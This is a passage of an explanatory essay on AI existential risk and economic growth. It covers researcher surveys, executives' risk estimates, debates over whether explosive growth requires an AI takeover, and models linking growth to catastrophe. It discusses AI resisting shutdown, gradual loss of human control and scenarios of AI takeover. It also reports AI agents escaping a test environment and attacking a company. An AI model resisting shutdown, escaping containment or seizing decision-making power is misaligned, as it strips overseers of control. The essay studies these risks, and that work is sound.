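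Her best evidence comes from respondents who could not remember thinking about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, or had discussed them a few times at most. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as everyone else's, so the 5% cannot be due to committed activists.

But this also makes the number less informative about the danger. If people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as people who have studied it, the answer may reflect a general sense that 5% means "unlikely but possible" more than any knowledge of AI. The surveys do show that most AI researchers are unwilling to dismiss the possibility, but they are much weaker evidence that the true risk is nearer 5% than 0.5%.

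Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its sample. It is hard to know which way this moves the results. Company employees who speak publicly give high estimates, but they chose to speak and may not be typical of their colleagues.

In the December 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, but fewer than half said the same of scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals. Portfolio also describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. Because deepfakes already exist, a researcher could easily give answers like these and still think extinction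 has a 5% chance in the long run.

### Hope and fear in the same person

We can't tell from the medians whether the same people expect both outcomes. Suppose everyone in one group gives radical prosperity and catastrophe a 10% chance each. In another group, half the members give prosperity 20% and catastrophe 0%, and the other half do the reverse. Both groups average 10% for each outcome, but only people in the first group think both are possible.

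Grace and colleagues can distinguish the two cases because they asked each person about the whole range of outcomes. They asked respondents to assume that people will at some point build machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), on balance good, neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

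A respondent might give these outcomes 25%, 40%, 15%, 12% and 8%. She thinks a good outcome is more than three times as likely as a bad one (65% to 20%), but she also sees an 8% chance of something like human extinction.

In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

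The result for the optimists is more informative than the one for the pessimists, because someone who expects things to go well but sees a 5% chance of extinction clearly has a mixed view. A pessimist who sees a 5% chance of a wonderful future could just be declining to rule anything out. The 64% who gave some chance to both extremes include people who gave each 1%.

Optimists were also less worried than everyone else, which the headline numbers hide. Of all respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%. Since 48% of the optimists did so, the share among the others must have been about 79%:

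(0.58 − 0.68 × 0.48) / 0.32 ≈ 0.79

So a mixed view is common, but the most optimistic people tend to think bad outcomes are less likely. This is partly built into the question, because the five probabilities must add up to 100% and giving more to one outcome leaves less for the others. The calculation also sorts people by how much more likely they think good outcomes are than bad ones, so giving extinction a high probability makes it harder to count as an optimist.

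Hope and fear have not consistently moved together over time. In 2016 the median researcher gave 20% to extremely good outcomes and 5% to extremely bad ones. By 2022 the median for extremely good outcomes had halved to 10%, while the median for extremely bad ones had not changed. Between 2022 and 2023 the average probability of both extremes fell slightly, with extremely bad outcomes dropping from 14% to 9%. The 18% from December 2024 comes from the separate questions on extinction and disempowerment, which tend to get higher answers, so the difference between it and the 9% is not evidence that fear has doubled.

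Researchers can share a mixed forecast and still disagree about what to do. Portfolio reports that in the latest survey, 34% would feel most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progress over the next five years were faster than it is now, 34% if it were slower, and 29% if it stayed at the current pace. Support for much slower progress rose from 5% to 9% in a year.

### Do people who forecast more growth also forecast more danger?

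No survey appears to have published both a growth forecast and a probability of existential catastrophe for each respondent, so nobody can yet say whether people who expect faster growth also think catastrophe is more likely. The "extremely good" outcome in the AI Impacts surveys can't substitute for a growth forecast, because a respondent might have imagined longer lives or less suffering in an economy of ordinary size. AI Impacts has put the anonymised answers from 2023 online, so anyone can work out how the probabilities individuals gave to "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes are related, but the requirement that each person's answers add up to 100% would still distort the result.

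The closest published figure on whether the same people expect both comes from the 59 safety leaders. Those who expected AI able to automate over 90% of jobs to arrive sooner tended to give higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. The correlation between the expected year and the risk was −0.25, so differences in the expected date account for only about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. With so few people, a standard approximation puts the true correlation anywhere between about −0.48 and just above zero. Expecting such AI early is also only loosely related to expecting high growth, since the economists gave cautious forecasts even for a world with very capable AI.

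Some group differences in the AI Impacts data are consistent with the idea that some people simply expect AI to change the world more than others do. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI earlier than other researchers did, and they gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes than men, both good and bad.

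Other comparisons between groups support the same conclusion, but only weakly. AI experts forecast more growth under rapid AI progress than superforecasters did, and AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a much higher probability of extinction than superforecasters. But the growth and extinction forecasts came from different people, years apart, and a pattern between groups need not hold within them. For example, the AI experts who expect the fastest growth might well be the least worried about the danger.

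In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, in which level 8 is comparable to electricity, level 9 to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, and that superforecasters gave almost the same chances. Both groups expected a larger effect than they had nine months earlier. The scale measures only the size of the effect, so AI that ended poverty and AI that ended humanity could both score a 10.

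Among the panel's superforecasters, 69.8% expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. The institute could test whether people who expect a bigger change are more hopeful, more frightened or both by matching these answers with each member's estimates of AI's importance and the chance of a mass-casualty disaster.

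### What the heads of AI companies have said

Several company heads have described both outcomes together. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at an event held by the news site Axios in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going really badly and a 75% chance of them going really well. He has been fairly specific about the good case, suggesting in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He was much vaguer about the bad case, and his 25% could include outcomes well short of extinction. His two numbers also leave no chance of an outcome in between, which few surveyed researchers would rule out.

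Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, told the Abundance Summit in March 2024 that there was some chance AI would end humanity. He said he probably agreed with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of about 10 or 20%, but he thought the likely benefits outweighed the danger.

In a January 2023 interview, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the good case was so good that a person would sound crazy talking about it, and that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". The remark shows that he takes both seriously, but he gave no probability for either, and what he said is compatible with a 1% risk of catastrophe or a 50% risk.

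All three men were speaking off the cuff and none gave a date, so the difference between Musk's 20% and Amodei's 25% should not be given much weight. Still, these are high numbers for people to give about a product they are building. Their companies do not obviously gain from them, though some critics suspect that talk of extinction is a way of advertising how powerful the technology is. When Palisade interviewed Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, she told people to be suspicious of what she said because the company pays her, according to SMARTmania.

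### Why they disagree

Field's survey found two broad camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool and expects it to be dangerous in the same ways as other powerful machines. The other sees advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that could resist being switched off. People in the first camp have little reason to give extinction more than a tiny probability, however capable they expect AI to become.

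The camps are tendencies in how people answered related questions, and many respondents would not fit neatly into either. The tool camp does not dismiss the whole subject. 78% of all Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey also found no consensus on whether AI will seek power. Grace and colleagues listed 11 traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each one by 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait the median respondent thought less likely than not. That trait is central to a well-known argument that AI could cause extinction, so a researcher who expects AI to seek power will naturally worry much more than one who doesn't.

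In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether extended discussion would narrow disagreements like this, and it published the results the following year as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked for events that would change their minds.

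At the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. By then the participants could explain the opposing view quite well, so misunderstanding alone did not explain the gap. They also largely agreed about how good AI would get, as both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly everything by 2100.

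The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Weighting each possible answer by its probability, they expected the result to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, SMARTmania reports. This is only partial evidence, because it shows AI agents evading restrictions but not surviving on their own or resisting a determined attempt to shut them down. A sceptic could reasonably treat it as a serious security failure and still consider extinction unlikely.

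Much of the disagreement was about time. The sceptics gave AI a roughly one-in-800 chance of ending humanity's prospects this century. Over the next thousand years, they gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to AI having severe effects such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Part of the change is because this event is broader than existential catastrophe. But the sceptics still saw a serious long-term risk from advanced AI. They mostly thought that the world changes slowly and that people would have time to respond.

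## Are radical prosperity and catastrophe linked?

Several economists and company heads think the AI most able to make people rich would also be the most able to destroy them. Other researchers think AI that poses no such danger could provide most of the gains. The two groups disagree partly about AI itself and partly because they use the word "linked" differently.

Radical prosperity and catastrophe could be linked in three ways. They could exclude each other, since people who die in a catastrophe will never enjoy the prosperity. They could both depend on the same AI capability, so that whatever makes very capable AI more likely makes both outcomes more likely. Or people might be unable to reduce the danger without giving up some of the gains. A forecaster can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

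### A worked example

Suppose transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe and a 45% chance of radical prosperity, and otherwise life goes on much as before. If it doesn't arrive, neither outcome happens. The total probability of catastrophe is then 40% × 15% = 6%, and that of radical prosperity is 40% × 45% = 18%.

After impressive new systems come out, the forecaster raises the 0.4 to 0.8. Both totals double, to 12% and 36%, even though the two outcomes never occur together in this example.

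The two events are negatively correlated here in the statistical sense. If they were independent, the chance of both happening would be 0.06 × 0.18, or about 1%, but it is zero. When Jones calls prosperity and catastrophe correlated, he evidently means that both are more likely if AI turns out to be extremely powerful.

The forecaster considers prosperity three times as likely as catastrophe both before and after she changes her mind about how soon powerful AI will arrive. News about timing therefore doesn't help her judge which of the two to expect. She needs evidence about whether people will be able to control the AI.

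Whether safety costs prosperity depends on how people pursue it. The table applies three invented measures to the original example.

| Measure | Catastrophe | Radical prosperity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 18% |
| A ban halves the chance of transformative AI, to 0.2 | 3% | 9% |
| Better alignment changes the chances given such AI to 0.05 and 0.55 | 2% | 22% |
| Strict human approval changes the chances given such AI to 0.05 and 0.30 | 2% | 12% |

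Better alignment makes prosperity more likely, because some futures that would have ended in disaster go well instead. Strict human approval reduces the risk of disaster by the same amount but also cuts the chance of prosperity by a third, while the ban halves both.

The example assumes that only one of the outcomes can happen, but in reality one might follow the other. Some of the disasters Growiec and Prettner describe begin with a boom. In one, the AI's goal covers only some of the things people need to survive. People live well until the AI discovers how to produce those things without the rest, such as fresh water or breathable air. In another, the AI stops working after it has replaced all the machines that people knew how to run.

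If all four probabilities in their formula are 0.5, a third of the chance of doom comes from futures in which the AI is well aligned at first and goes wrong later. People in those futures might enjoy many years of radical prosperity before the catastrophe.

### The case for a common cause

Jones's case for the correlation starts with new ideas, which have made people richer over the past few centuries. So far, all of them have come from a limited number of human researchers. With AI, he told SIEPR, "you can just spin up a million instances of it". A million AI researchers cleverer than any human could raise growth enormously, but they would also be very hard to stop if they pursued the wrong goal. A weaker AI would be safer but add less to growth.

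Jones offers this as a plausible guess. He also told SIEPR that both outcomes may prove unlikely. That fits his claim, since weak AI would bring neither.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also attributes both prosperity and catastrophe to the same technology. He expects AI to contribute to enormous advances in biology and economic development, and he calls the dangers a "rite of passage" that he believes humanity can survive. His view is compatible with the two having a common cause, but it doesn't imply that each gain requires accepting a certain amount of danger.

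The gains and the dangers may still depend on different AI abilities. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that bottlenecks, which he calls "weak links", will delay the gains and may bring the dangers sooner. Suppose a hospital needs ten things to go right, and the worst of them limits how many patients it can treat. AI that perfects the other nine may not help it treat more patients, but an attacker who disables any one of the ten can close the hospital.

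AI therefore needs to be good at nearly everything to cause an economic boom, but a criminal may only need it to be good at hacking or virology. In slides for a February 2026 talk on the same subject, Jones imagines someone using a future chatbot to design a virus that is more lethal than Ebola and causes no symptoms for three months. He suggests that nuclear weapons have been manageable because so few people have them. He separately discusses the danger from AI that has its own goals, which he compares to the approach of an alien spaceship.

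Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises Jones's essay as predicting that AI will keep improving very quickly but have only modest effects on growth in the medium term. If so, people could face serious danger for years before they see much of the prosperity.

The worked example leaves out this possibility by assuming that catastrophe requires transformative AI. Suppose there is a further 20% chance of AI that is powerful enough to help build a terrible weapon but not to transform the economy. If that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance of catastrophe rises from 6% to 7%, and the chance of prosperity stays at 18%. Not all misuse would count towards this total, because some disasters, such as a successful attack on the banking system, would probably not be existential catastrophes.

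### Does explosive growth require an AI takeover?

Growiec and Prettner make the much stronger claim that a true growth explosion can only happen if AI takes over, because human decisions would otherwise slow growth. If they are right, explosive growth requires accepting the risk that the AI in charge has the wrong goals.

In their model, as in the growth models described earlier, output rises in proportion to the stock of machines once machines can do all the work. If some of the thinking still needs people, output Y eventually depends on both machines and people:

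Y = F(αK, γAhN)

K is the stock of robots, computers and other machines, N is the number of people, h is their skill and A is the level of technology, while α and γ are constants. Because the economy needs both inputs, adding machines helps little unless people also become more productive. Growiec and Prettner therefore expect growth of 20 to 30% a year with full automation, in line with the historical growth of computing power, and assume 1.75% without a takeover.

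Growiec and Prettner argue that producing goods and services takes managerial, political and military decisions as well as ordinary work. If people keep making those decisions, human decision-making will limit the rest of production. Full automation therefore means that machines make these decisions too, which Growiec and Prettner count as a takeover.

History suggests that a few human tasks can slow a whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines improved as they actually did, the country would have lost 87% of the growth in total factor productivity that it achieved by 2023. Better machines weren't enough, and businesses also had to keep finding new work for them. The 87% figure is uncertain because the draft is preliminary and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate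 which tasks businesses had automated, a measurement they call "heroic".

They also imagine AI doing a third of the economy's work, roughly all its office and other cognitive work, with infinite productivity. The gain in total output is

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of the economy that AI takes over (here 1/3), and σ measures how easily the economy can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ, which makes the gain slightly less than 20%. With σ at 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 output more than triples. The formula keeps the output of all other tasks fixed, so it ignores whatever the displaced office workers might do instead.

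Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links are the main reason economists expect so much less growth than AI researchers do. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, takes the more optimistic view. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones and Tonetti consider, because he expects automation to happen sooner.

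**Would supervised AI leave growth at 1.75%?** Growiec and Prettner assume this figure based on historical data. They say that transformative AI would raise growth somewhat even without a takeover, but their calculations don't include this increase. Their two growth rates differ by at least 18 percentage points, while RAND found a difference of 3.8 points between fully autonomous AI and AI that only assists people.

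The argument depends most on whether supervision has to grow with the economy. If every extra dollar of output needed the same amount of human checking, people would soon run out of time. But the head of a large company doesn't make a thousand times as many decisions as the head of a small one. She sets the aims, checks samples of the work and handles the exceptions.

Suppose the 5% of work left to people in the earlier bottleneck example is supervision. Even if supervision didn't improve, output could still rise twentyfold, which would take about 11 years at 30% a year. A twentyfold rise is slightly more than US growth per person since 1870.

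A boom that lasted indefinitely would be much harder to supervise. At 30% growth a year, output rises tenfold in just under nine years. If people's ability to supervise grew by only 1.75% a year, it would rise by about 16% in that time, so they could keep up only if ten times as much output needed no more than 16% more human attention. Growiec and Prettner's argument is therefore stronger for permanent explosive growth than for a single enormous boom.

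The 11-year calculation is generous, because most people couldn't supervise an AI that designs drugs or runs a power grid. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, also expect competent supervisors to become scarcer. Young professionals learn by doing routine work, so if AI does that work, fewer of them will become experts. Existing experts will help train the AI that replaces them. Using AI to check other AI could create false confidence, because both might have the same blind spots.

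But Catalini and colleagues disagree with Growiec and Prettner about what supervision does. They think people can't get more value from AI than they can verify. A company that stops checking may report more output, but some of it will be wrong or useless, or will meet its targets without doing what anyone wanted. They call the extreme case a "Hollow Economy", where measured output grows explosively but the real benefit is much smaller. On this view, better checking raises both safety and prosperity, as better alignment does in the table. Their argument is theoretical, but it fits how AI first spread in uses like chat, images and short pieces of code, where people can check the results in seconds.

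*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also objects to treating people as a bottleneck, partly because a fully automated society might make people feel useless. That concern is a reason to value a boom less, but it doesn't show that people could supervise AI without slowing growth.

**Does everything have to be automated?** According to Growiec and Prettner, earlier work by Growiec shows that fully automating either production or research is enough for explosive growth. This seems to weaken their conclusion, because if automating research is enough, people could perhaps keep control of the army, the courts and the government while AI ran the laboratories. But they might not be able to confine AI to the laboratories for long, since research needs equipment and energy. In Jones and Tonetti's model, researchers use ordinary goods to produce ideas, so a bottleneck in the rest of the economy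 slows research too.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a boom that relies mostly on physical work. AI and robots extract materials, assemble more robots and build new factories, power plants and chips, and growth accelerates until natural resources run short. The robots have to replace nearly all skilled human labour, but the process does not obviously require them to decide who governs.

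**Is letting AI decide the same as losing control?** Fast growth might require AI to make most decisions, but it doesn't require people to give up the power to take those decisions back. A board of directors, for example, lets a chief executive make thousands of decisions and can still dismiss her. Growiec and Prettner expect the shift to AI decision-making to be permanent for other reasons, which may be good but don't depend on what growth requires. They argue that AI would keep improving much faster than people, and that an AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

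In practice, the power to take decisions back could disappear gradually. A government that no longer understood its own power grid could legally switch off the AI running it but might not dare to. Competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI makes this more likely, and Growiec and Prettner doubt that anyone could resist that pressure for long.

Their argument therefore suggests that explosive growth lasting decades would make a takeover easier, because it probably requires people to stop approving most individual decisions. It doesn't support their stronger conclusion that a takeover has to happen before the growth can start.

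### The case for getting the gains without the danger

Growiec and Prettner think AI that can do only some kinds of work would pose no existential risk but would raise growth only a little. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people don't have to choose between weak AI and a single, all-powerful agent. He expects AI to develop as a large collection of services, such as chip design or drug testing, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, including speed up AI research, without any one of them having long-term plans of its own.

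Drexler also thinks human supervision needn't slow this down much, because basic AI research could proceed quickly with little guidance while people concentrate on what they want AI to do in the world. His view contradicts the idea that fast progress requires a takeover, since people would still choose the goals.

One worry is that customers will prefer AI that combines the services and carries out a whole project by itself, since a company that wants a new drug doesn't want to coordinate 50 separate systems. Many services could also together cause harm that none would cause alone, just as traders who each follow sensible rules can crash a market. Drexler has shown that very capable AI doesn't logically have to be a single agent, but it is much less clear that companies will choose to build it as separate services.

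Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to remove agency altogether. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but doesn't act in it. One part would develop theories to account for what people have observed, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would give probabilities instead of confident answers, so people could see when the system was unsure. Researchers could use it to find new medicines, or to estimate whether an action proposed by a more autonomous AI was likely to cause harm.

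Science is a large part of what people hope AI will improve, so a good Scientist AI could bring many of the benefits. But people would have to carry out its ideas or build robots to do so, which might bring the bottlenecks back. Someone could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action. And a system that understood biology well enough to cure diseases could also help a terrorist create a disease. Bengio's proposal mainly addresses the risk of an AI pursuing goals of its own, so people would still need safeguards against misuse.

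Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect both the gains and the dangers to develop slowly. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that after a better model is invented, companies still have to turn it into useful products, and then people have to change their habits and organisations. Factories, for example, saw little benefit from electricity until their owners redesigned the buildings and the way people worked. Though they call AI "normal", they still consider it important, comparing it to electricity and the internet.

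Narayanan and Kapoor also think people worry too much about how intelligent AI is and too little about how much power they give it. A very clever system can't run a bank unless the bank lets it. Companies have a strong incentive not to hand important work to AI they can't control, because its mistakes would cost them money. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of directing and monitoring AI.

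Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Jones that the gains will take a long time, but Jones finds this more worrying, because attackers can use AI against a hospital that may spend ten years deciding whether to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders will have AI too, and that the best protection is usually outside the model. Email filters, for example, can stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. This reply is persuasive for fraud and ordinary hacking, where people can learn from many small failures, but less reassuring for a pandemic, where the first failure might kill millions of people.

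Some companies may also adopt AI long before they can control it properly, especially if their competitors get most of the benefit and the public bears most of the risk. Catalini and colleagues expect this because using AI without checking it can be profitable even when it is bad for society.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: no prosperity to weigh

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would bring catastrophe and no lasting prosperity. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask how much danger people should accept in exchange for the gains.

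Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) starts from how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into code, and nobody can reliably read its goals from those numbers. The goals may therefore be quite different from what the engineers intended. Similarly, evolution favoured people who had more surviving children, yet people invented contraception. The book argues that an AI far more capable than humanity would use the world's energy and materials for its own purposes. People would die because it took resources they needed, or because they might get in its way.

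In the worked example, this means raising the chance of catastrophe to almost 1 and lowering the chance of prosperity to almost 0 if superintelligence arrives. Increasing the probability of superintelligence from 0.4 to 0.8 would then double only the chance of catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner's formula gives the same result, because cornucopia is impossible if misalignment is certain.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that weaker AI is useful, but they argue that its benefits are not a reason to build superintelligence, because people could have them without it. They also accept that humanity might one day build superintelligence safely using much better methods.

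Their argument has a gap, because an AI whose goals differ from ours would not necessarily kill everyone. An AI that cared about people even slightly might leave them enough to live on, since that would take very little of its resources. Defenders can answer that an AI with a slightly wrong idea of human welfare might still create a terrible world, or that the AI might not care about people at all. Both are reasonable, but neither seems certain enough to justify near-total confidence in doom.

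They also argue that people will get only one chance to get alignment right. Engineers normally learn from failures, but a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals wouldn't let anyone correct it. Growiec and Prettner include this among their six reasons for thinking alignment is hard. Yet they also describe companies and governments giving up control gradually, in which case people might see many smaller failures first and learn from them. Much of the disagreement is about whether those lessons would still apply to a much more capable system.

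### What would tell these views apart?

For a long time, economic growth will be a poor test of whether machines will eventually do every task. When Jones and Tonetti assume that automation continues at roughly its historical pace, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3% of tasks forever. Rapid growth soon would be more informative. In their model, growth would pass 6% a year by 2030 if the whole economy improved as quickly as the computer industry has.

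Researchers could study how much human checking AI needs by comparing similar companies that do and don't require people to approve the AI's decisions, and by counting the hours of checking per unit of output. If the hours fell sharply without a rise in serious errors, human supervision would look much less like an obstacle to growth. If companies that stopped checking consistently grew faster and had no more failures than the others, Growiec and Prettner's argument would look stronger. Growth followed by expensive hidden failures would support Catalini and colleagues.

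It would also help to know whether people can take back decisions they have handed to AI. A company might let AI run its purchasing for two years, then return the job to people for a month. If such trials became steadily more expensive or impossible, delegation would be turning into a takeover, even if nobody had intended it.

The designs Drexler and Bengio propose would have to compete with autonomous agents in the market. If laboratories using limited services or question-answering systems made discoveries as quickly as those using agents, companies could choose the safer design and lose little. A large, lasting advantage for agents would suggest that the gains are hard to separate from the danger.

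The order of events would help to decide between Jones's view and that of Narayanan and Kapoor. A severe AI-enabled attack while economic growth was still ordinary would support Jones's view that weak links delay the gains more than the dangers. If AI were very good at hacking and biology for many years and defenders still kept the damage small, Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look more plausible.

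Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is the hardest to test safely. Good behaviour from current AI doesn't refute it, because a system with the wrong goals might behave well while people could still switch it off. In a better test, researchers would give an AI a hidden goal, and a separate team would try to identify it from the system's internal workings and predict what the AI would do in a new situation. Repeated success with increasingly capable systems would weaken the claim that nobody can know what an AI is trying to achieve.

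## Does faster growth itself raise or lower the danger?

The speed of economic growth might change the odds of catastrophe, whatever AI can do. Growth brings more dangerous technology, but it also makes people rich enough to pay for protection. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Up to that rate, people don't have to give up prosperity to improve their chances of survival.

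They object that earlier work treats a stagnant economy as perfectly safe. The world already has nuclear weapons and laboratories that can modify viruses, and those dangers would remain if growth stopped today. In the first draft of the paper, Aschenbrenner (2019) suggested that we may live in a "time of perils", with enough technology to destroy ourselves but not enough wealth to spend much on preventing it.

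### Why growth could make people safer

In an earlier version that sets out the model in full, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) begin with a world where the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If advanced technology never becomes safe, a catastrophe happens sooner or later, however fast people develop it. If it does become safe, faster progress shortens the dangerous period. Sending the world back to 1924 might make it safer for a while, but people would then have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

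They then let people pay for safety. Technology allows people to consume an amount A, but they consume only a share x of it. They give up the rest, either by spending it on things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky technologies. The hazard rate is

δ = d A^α x^β

where d sets the overall level of danger, α measures how fast better technology raises it, and β measures how fast sacrifices lower it. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all of the gain, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep their consumption where it was and give up the whole gain, x halves and the hazard rate halves too, since 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2. This only works because β is larger than α. Otherwise people could not reduce the danger without becoming poorer, and survival would require consumption to fall towards zero.

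How much people will give up for safety depends on their risk aversion, written γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as they get richer. A second car is worth less than the first, but having both makes staying alive more valuable. When γ is above 1, this effect leads a rich society to keep cutting the hazard rate, fast enough to have some chance of surviving indefinitely. When γ is 1 or less, eventual catastrophe is certain even under the best policy. Below 1, the hazard rate settles at a level above zero, and faster growth may shorten the time humanity can expect to survive.

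Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics. At first, people in their simulation give up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, they start giving up some consumption, and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. They set today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year and growth at 2%. In the simulation, the hazard rate then peaks at a little under 0.2% around the middle of this century, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely.

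They then imagine that technology suddenly jumps ten years ahead. The chance of long-run survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points, because people skip ten years of danger. But on the same figures, the risk of catastrophe in the next ten years rises from about 1.1% to 1.3%, because people spend that decade with more advanced technology and still make no sacrifices. A forecaster should therefore raise a p(doom) for the next ten years but lower one for all time.

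The long-run sacrifices in this simulation are very large. The share of potential output that people consume eventually shrinks by 1.2% a year, halving about every 58 years, so consumption grows at 0.8% a year instead of 2%. By comparison, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure leaves out a lot, such as the output that countries forgo because of regulation, but actual sacrifices are still far smaller than those in the simulation.

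There is some evidence that richer societies spend more on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points to the rising share of spending that goes to health care and to the sharp increase in research on alternative energy. The health figures are weak evidence about extinction, because patients get most of the benefit of the treatment they pay for, while a country that pays to prevent a global catastrophe shares the benefit with everyone else, including countries that paid nothing.

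### Where the result fails

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is about speeding up all technologies together, so it doesn't show that speeding up AI alone would lower the danger. If AI improved quickly while vaccines, computer security and methods of controlling AI improved at their usual pace, people might develop dangerous technology before they had protection against it. But AI could also speed up work on that protection, so the overall effect depends on which kinds of research it helps most.

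Policy might also fail to respond. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology grows. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of time, the total hazard is finite and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology instead accelerates, growing in proportion to time to the power of 1.5, the measures never catch up and the chance falls to zero.

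Governments could fail to respond even if their citizens were very rich. A commenter in a 2019 discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, pointed out that a country may spend on dangerous weapons because it fears conquest, and that this fear doesn't go away as consumption rises. In a draft paper, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) concludes that if racing makes the competitors richer, they eventually become rich enough to stop, but that teams racing to build powerful AI may still spend less on safety than would be best for everyone. A team with a large lead can be more careful.

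Some of the danger may come from developing technology rather than having it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates these two dangers for AI. A system already in use could escape control in any month, so slower progress adds months of exposure. Training each stronger system adds a separate risk, and slower progress spreads these risks over a longer period without removing any. In Gan's model, extra time therefore helps only if safety research produces better protection during it.

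But faster progress may also make each stage more dangerous. To allow for this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard rate, or yearly danger, by the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard rate, but people spend half as long at each stage, so the total risk doubles. In general, when policy doesn't change, faster progress raises total risk if ζ is above 1, lowers it if ζ is below 1, and has no effect if ζ is 1.

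If people are already making sacrifices and choose them well, faster progress can lower total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1, because the extra danger makes them more careful. This assumes that one precaution can cover many experiments. Testing sewage for new viruses does this, but protective equipment doesn't, since every laboratory needs its own. If all the danger came from developing new technology, stopping that development completely would be safest.

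In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth lowers the danger largely because societies regulate strictly sooner if they get rich sooner, so the two are not arguing against regulation.

### An economy that doesn't respond

Growiec and Prettner expect much the same rise and fall in risk after an AI takeover if the AI can correct its goals as people learn more. They also consider an AI whose goals become fixed before anyone realises that growth is causing harm, so it keeps expanding the economy and takes no precautions. The side effects might include a greater chance of nuclear war, pollution that slowly poisons people, or an automated world in which people lose their sense of purpose and ties to each other.

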